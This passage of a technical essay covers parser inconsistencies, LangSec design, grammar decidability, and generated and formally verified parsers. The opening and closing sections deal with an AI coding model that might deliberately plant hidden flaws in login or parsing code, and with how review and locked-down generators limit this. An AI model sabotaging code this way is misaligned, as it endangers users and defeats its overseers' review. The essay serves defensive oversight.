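The extra review can be worthwhile even if an accident is much more likely. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of an accident still leave almost a 5% chance that the model planted the flaw. If the login system protects customers' accounts, that chance easily justifies spending a week checking the model's other login code.

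The team should record the cause as undetermined unless the code contains an explicit path or the model's actions show that it knew about the flaw. Calling every unexplained case a mistake could hide a pattern. Suppose the model's normal error rate predicts one such flaw a year in login code, and the team finds five in one year. Chance alone would produce five or more in about 0.4% of years. If closer testing of that code doesn't explain the excess, the team should stop using the model for logins, even if each of the five flaws has an innocent explanation.

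## Removing inconsistencies by design

Even if nobody can establish whether a parser inconsistency was planted, the team can rebuild its input handling so that flaws of this kind have fewer places to occur. LangSec, the school of research to which Momot and colleagues belong, has a procedure for this:

1. Write a grammar that defines every valid input, and keep it as simple as the job allows.
2. Check the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it. The code that does this is a recognizer.
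3. Reject input that doesn't fit, without trying to repair it.
4. Pass the parsed structure to the rest of the system, so that no other component has to read the original bytes.

In the toy example from the section on differential testing, the first-copy and last-copy readers disagreed on four of the 16 possible records. If the grammar requires an a field followed by a b field, only four records are valid, and the two readers agree on all of them. Each pair of values can also be written in only one valid way, so a check that compares records as text can't miss a record because its fields are in a different order.

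The third step rules out well-meant corrections. For example, Momot and colleagues advise against adding a missing end marker or discarding only the invalid part of a message, because attackers can use such corrections to turn harmless-looking input into an attack.

The fourth step is harder when components run on different machines, because one has to send bytes to the other. The first component can write a new message from its parsed structure instead of forwarding the original. Zoom's server did this with chat messages, but Ali and Smith point out that its new messages preserved the malformed characters. Rewriting a message therefore helps only if the first component has checked every layer of the format.

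### Seven patterns behind input flaws

Momot and colleagues describe seven patterns in software and formats that lead to input flaws:

| Pattern | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing, with checks scattered through the code that uses the input | The Rails web framework let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder because no check filtered dots from the path (CVE-2016-0752) | Finish the checks in a separate stage |
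| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted users' scripts in a full programming language, and its filter failed to contain them (CVE-2015-1427) | Use a small language made for the task |
| An overly complex input language | Instructions in an image file could make Adobe Reader write pixels outside the image's memory (CVE-2013-2729) | Simplify the format |
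| Differing interpretations | Android's verifier and installer read the same package differently | Write a clear specification and generate parsers from it |
| An incomplete specification | An obsolete protocol in OpenSSL could send part of a key unencrypted, with few rules about when (CVE-2016-0703) | Define the meaning, content, length and position of every field |
| A field with two purposes | In a protocol for setting clocks, the field that selected a key could also mean "authentication not required" | Add a separate field |
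| Tolerance of invalid input | In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL answered requests that misstated their own length, and leaked memory | Reject the input |

Only the fourth pattern is a parser inconsistency by definition, but others, such as an incomplete specification or tolerance of invalid input, can cause one.

The estimate that better design would have prevented 35 of 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities depends on these patterns and on how the researchers read each vulnerability report. They attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input, leaving 11 for the other patterns. They blamed none on an overly complex input language. The 12 they considered beyond LangSec's reach generally involved cryptography or interference between parts of a program running at the same time.

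They don't report how many of the 35 involved two parsers disagreeing. The estimate therefore supports strict input handling in general but doesn't show what share of parser inconsistencies the procedure would remove.

### Which grammars a program can compare

Momot and colleagues want grammars to be simple partly so that a program can decide whether two of them are equivalent, which is possible only for some kinds of language.

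A program can recognize a regular language with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. The calendar's dates, written with digits and slashes, form a regular language, but a format that allows unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists, does not.

A deterministic context-free language allows nesting. Its recognizer needs a stack, a pile of notes that it can add to or remove from only at the top. The recognizer adds a note for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. At every point, the input and the top note determine its next step.

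A recognizer for a general context-free language also needs only a stack, but it may have to explore more than one possible next step. The grammar may even allow several valid structures for the same input.

Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, list what a program can always decide about two grammars of each kind:

| Language class | Do they accept the same inputs? | Do they also build the same structures? |
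|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Decidable |
| General context-free | Undecidable | Decidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every pair of grammars. According to Ali and Smith, the proof that one can decide whether two grammars define the same language, if the languages are deterministic context-free, dates only from 1997. Momot and colleagues call it "hardly practical" for developers to check their parsers with the general method.

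The last row looks odd because the stricter question is the easier one. Suppose two grammars describe subtraction, one grouping numbers from the left and the other from the right. Under the first, 8 − 3 − 2 means (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, while under the second it means 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Both accept the same inputs, so they would count as equivalent in a test that compared only acceptance.

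To compare the structures, a program can change each rule in both grammars to put brackets around what it produces. The first grammar then gives [[[8] − 3] − 2] and the second gives [8 − [3 − [2]]]. The brackets record the structure, so the original grammars build the same structures exactly when the bracketed ones accept the same inputs. The bracketed grammars are always deterministic, so a program can decide whether they do.

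Ali and Smith argue that this stricter comparison is what matters for parser inconsistencies. If they are right, undecidability is a weaker reason to avoid general context-free grammars than LangSec researchers have suggested. Speed is another reason to avoid them. Doubling an input's length about doubles a deterministic parser's running time, but can increase a general parser's eightfold.

Identical structures can still have different meanings, as GitLab's method-override flaw showed. Ali and Smith suggest attribute grammars, which attach information about meaning to each rule. The most powerful attribute grammars can contain arbitrary code, and no program can decide in every case whether two such grammars are equivalent.

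The theory also needs grammars to compare, but most existing parsers are ordinary code without one. Ali and Smith saw one program that parsed its input by running grep, a text-search tool, to look for a keyword. Differential testing remains the fallback for parsers without a grammar.

### Why real formats fit the theory poorly

Lucas and colleagues compared 11 common formats and protocols with these language classes and found that only JSON and web addresses were context-free. A common obstacle is the length field, a number that says how much data follows. If "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" isn't, the parser has to read the number and then count, and no context-free grammar can express this when the number can be arbitrarily large. PDF is harder still, because it contains a table of positions that sends the parser to other parts of the file.

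Lucas and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy, the 1950s classification that includes the context-free languages, "does not accurately capture the data formats we have designed". This is a problem for some of LangSec's earlier advice. Momot and colleagues said that Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data, can stay within the deterministic context-free limit, but Lucas and colleagues place it outside the context-free languages altogether.

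The two papers also differ over ABNF, the notation that many internet standards use for their grammars. Momot and colleagues recommend it partly because it can represent length fields. According to Lucas and colleagues, it covers exactly the context-free languages, so standards often include further rules in English. Two programmers using the same grammar can still read those rules differently.

The rule that anything too complex for such a notation is too complex to be safe would exclude PNG images, ZIP archives and ordinary web requests, which few teams can give up. The rule is more useful to a team designing a new internal format, because that team can keep the format simple.

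In principle, most of these formats are finite, because their length fields have a maximum value. A parser could look up every possible input in a table, but the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. It is more practical to define new classes of languages that suit real formats. Calc-regular languages, introduced in 2017, add length fields to regular languages, and a program can parse them in time proportional to the input's length. They cover the structure of PNG apart from its checksums, but not JSON's nesting or PDF's jumps.

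Even for JSON, a context-free grammar can't express every useful rule. It can require matching brackets, but if names can be any text, it can't require all the names in an object to be different. The program must check separately for duplicates after parsing the object and before anything uses the values. The toy grammar could rule out duplicates only because it had two fixed keys.

### Sharing or generating the parser

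The simplest way to stop two parsers from disagreeing is to delete one and use the other everywhere. Android eventually moved several components to a shared ZIP library, but ruby-saml kept both of its parsers for compatibility. Sharing works best when the components use the same programming language and one team controls them. A proxy and a web server from different makers can't easily share code. Components that share a parser can still disagree if they configure it differently, and any error in the parser affects them all.

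Components that can't share a parser may still be able to share a grammar. Hammer is a toolkit for doing this in C, and also works with Java, Python, Go and several other languages. The programmer builds large parsers out of small ones. A parser for a list, for example, combines an opening bracket, values separated by commas, and a closing bracket, so the code looks much like the grammar. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a reviewer could compare two such parsers by eye.

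Hammer offers five parsing methods behind one interface, and the same grammar can behave differently under different methods. The most general one, Packrat, tries alternatives in order and keeps the first that fits. If a rule allows "a" or "ab" and the input is "ab", Packrat matches the "a" and then rejects the input because of the leftover "b", while a parser that treats the alternatives equally accepts it. Two components that share a grammar should therefore also use the same method.

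Toolkits of this kind are less helpful for rules about meaning, such as whether a total matches the items on an invoice. Wallach (2025) makes this criticism in *Parsers*, a talk about DARPA-funded work, and describes an alternative called DaeDaLus. Users describe both the format and the rules about meaning in one specialized language, and DaeDaLus generates a C++ or Haskell parser from that description. A companion tool uses the same description to generate valid test inputs. Wallach reports that DaeDaLus parsers are sometimes three to five times faster than those from other generators.

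As far as Ali and colleagues knew in 2021, few developers had adopted LangSec tools and nobody had studied how easy the tools were to use. Adding a generated parser to an existing program makes the code more complex and slower, although the researchers expected the effect to be small in a large program. *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025) presents a framework that generates parsers for microcontrollers.

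Generating parsers also shifts responsibility for correctness to the generator's maintainers. They can test the generator more thoroughly than most teams could test a single parser, but a mistake in it can affect every parser it produces.

### What a verified parser proves

A formally verified parser comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code matches a formal description of the format. The EverParse toolkit generates such parsers, and Microsoft uses parsers of this kind in its operating system and cloud services.

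*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends EverParse to CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON. A developer describes the valid messages in a language called CDDL, and the tool generates a parser in C or Rust. A proof shows that the parser handles memory safely and returns the result the description requires. It also shows that every value has only one valid encoding, so an attacker can't change a message's bytes without changing what it means.

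The tool also rejects ambiguous descriptions. If a field can hold "a whole number or anything", the number 42 fits both alternatives, so the developer has to rewrite the rule. This catches some disagreements between parsers before anyone has written one.

The part of the toolkit that handles CBOR took about 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of implementation and proof. The toolmakers do this work once, and their users write only the description. The speed is competitive for some tasks. Checking and reading a record with eight numbers took 3.33 microseconds, compared with 1.91 and 3.78 for two unverified libraries. Looking up entries in a large map took about half as long as with either library, but reading large nested lists took nearly twice as long.

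The researchers also generated a parser for COSE, a standard for signed and encrypted CBOR messages. The standard states its official rules in prose and adds an unofficial CDDL description, which conflicted with the prose in two places. In one, the description omitted a rule that two particular fields must not appear together. The researchers corrected the description first. Otherwise, the tool could have proved the parser correct by the wrong rules. The parser recognizes only one encoding, so it rejects valid COSE messages that use any other.

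The reference parser that Zhou and colleagues built for mobile-network messages shows why some formats can't have such a strong guarantee. Let s be the program that writes a message as bits, and p the parser that reads it. They wanted to prove two properties:

- p(s(a)) = a. If the program writes a message a and reads it back, it gets the same message.
- s(p(b)) = b, unless p rejects b. If the program reads some bits b and writes the result, it gets the same bits.

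The second property fails when a message contains extensions, which are fields added by a newer version of the standard. An older phone has to skip fields it doesn't know, so they are missing if it writes the message out again. For these messages, the researchers proved only that the program can write the result, not that its bits match the original. The standard itself requires old and new components to read different amounts of the same message, which matters for security because a check in the older component doesn't cover the fields it skips.

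Their parser was about four times slower than C libraries and four times faster than Python ones. That is fast enough for a reference parser in tests, but could be too slow for a busy network.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) uses EverParse to decide which requests a server should allow. One of the flaws that prompted the work was CVE-2025-0108, in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. Two proxy layers simplified the same web address differently, which let attackers bypass the login.

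Their system compares each requested address with an exact list and replaces it with a number, rejecting any address that isn't on the list. It then puts the number in a 75-byte block, along with the request type, the user's role and permissions, and up to eight rules. A verified program scans the block once and accepts it only if a rule allows the request. Unused rule slots contain a value that can't match any request, so an empty set of rules denies everything.

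The researchers wrote 245 lines of specification, from which the tool generated about 4,000 lines of C. By comparison, the hand-written proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of 10,000 lines, is about 480,000 lines long. One proof covers every policy that can be written in the system's small language, so an administrator can edit the policy without a new proof.

The language doesn't allow wildcards, so a rule can't cover every address under a particular folder. The proof assumes that the compiler and other tools work correctly. It shows that the program enforces the policy, not that the policy is a good one. It also doesn't cover what the application does after the gate accepts a request. If the application parses the original web address again, the gate and the application could disagree about it, as before.

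The three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What it removes | Main cost | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared parser | Differences between separate parsers | Every component has to be able to use it | The parser, its settings and the code that uses its results |
| Generated parsers | Most hand-written parsing code | Learning the tool and fitting it into existing software | The grammar, the generator and the rules about meaning |
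| Verified parsers | Differences between the code and its formal description | Limits on the format, and sometimes the loss of valid messages | The description, the proof's assumptions and the code outside the proof |

### Whether to tolerate malformed input

All of this conflicts with the robustness principle, an old rule of internet engineering that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. The rule appeared in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, just after an acknowledgment that people might interpret the specification differently. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) reassesses it on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, which helps guide the internet's technical development.

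Many engineers credit the principle with much of the internet's success. Specifications always contain mistakes, and a flawed protocol that people can use is worth more than a perfect one that exists only on paper. Tolerance lets programs by different makers work together before anyone has settled the details. Sometimes it is also the only option, because some devices never receive updates.

Strictness can also cause failures. Internet providers use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes their traffic can take. The 2006 standard required a network to reset its connection with a neighbor after receiving an invalid message. But networks can pass on information without checking it, so the neighbor might be repeating another network's mistake. Many networks ignored the rule and only stopped using the affected route.

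Over time, however, tolerance makes mistakes harder to remove. If existing programs accept a mistake, developers have little reason to fix it, and every new program has to accept it too. Thomson and Schinazi argue that developers should keep specifications and programs up to date instead. They want programs to fail visibly on input that the rules don't cover, so that somebody notices the problem. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some engineers were concerned about how widely the advice applies.

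Momot and colleagues go further and blame the principle for decades of vulnerable software. They concede that a program may have to support a faulty client, but they would then add the client's input to the specification, so that everyone can see what the program accepts.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2015 a new standard replaced BGP's harsh rule with precise instructions for each kind of error, so networks still tolerate some faulty messages but have a common rule for handling them. This kind of tolerance needn't cause a parser inconsistency. Tolerance becomes dangerous when each programmer decides separately what a malformed message was supposed to mean.

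When one component checks an input and another acts on it, it is safer to reject anything the rules don't cover. Thomson and Schinazi consider the problems caused by tolerating such input especially serious where security depends on components agreeing on what it means. The argument for tolerance is stronger for web pages, because people without training often write them. Before making a parser stricter, a team can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and record what the new one would have rejected. The team can then contact the senders or add a precise rule that accepts their messages.

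### What changes for AI-written code

A generated parser gives an AI model less freedom to hide a flaw. In the access-control system, a reviewer could read 245 lines of specification instead of 4,000 lines of C. The build system should regenerate the parser for every release, using a version of the parser generator that the model can't change, and discard any edits to the generated code. A special case for one account name would then have to appear in the grammar or outside the parser.

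The grammar therefore needs the most careful review. A single extra alternative could allow a repeated field, and a verified tool would then produce a parser that accepts it. A person or a different model should compare each rule with the format's specification. The comparison is worthwhile even when the grammar comes from the standard itself, as the COSE description shows.

The code that uses the parsed result also needs checking, because valid input isn't always safe. In June 2020, a correctly formatted picture made some Android phones restart endlessly when people set it as their background. Ali and colleagues explain that the phone's color conversion could turn a valid image into an invalid one. A recognizer for the original format would have accepted the picture. In an AI-written change, a similar mistake might be a calculation that fails for one permitted value, or two components that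 interpret the same value differently.

The reviewer should also look for code that bypasses the parser, such as a short search through the original message for one missing field. The easiest protection is to stop passing the original bytes beyond the recognizer. If a later component needs them, for example to verify a signature, the team should record why and add that component to the inventory.

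A proof applies to a system only if its assumptions hold, and a reviewer can check those assumptions. Iammongkol and colleagues list nine core assumptions, including one about the code that copies bytes into the verified program's input. If an AI tool changes that code, the proof remains formally valid but may no longer apply to the system.

AI can also help write the missing grammars. Wallach describes a project in which a language model read the code of Open5GS, an open-source system for running mobile networks, and worked out the rules that its messages had to follow. The researchers then generated invalid messages to test those rules and remove ones the model had made up. They found 42 bugs, 41 of them confirmed by the time of the talk. A grammar recovered from code may include an existing flaw as valid behavior, so somebody has to compare it with the official specification before generating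 a new parser from it.
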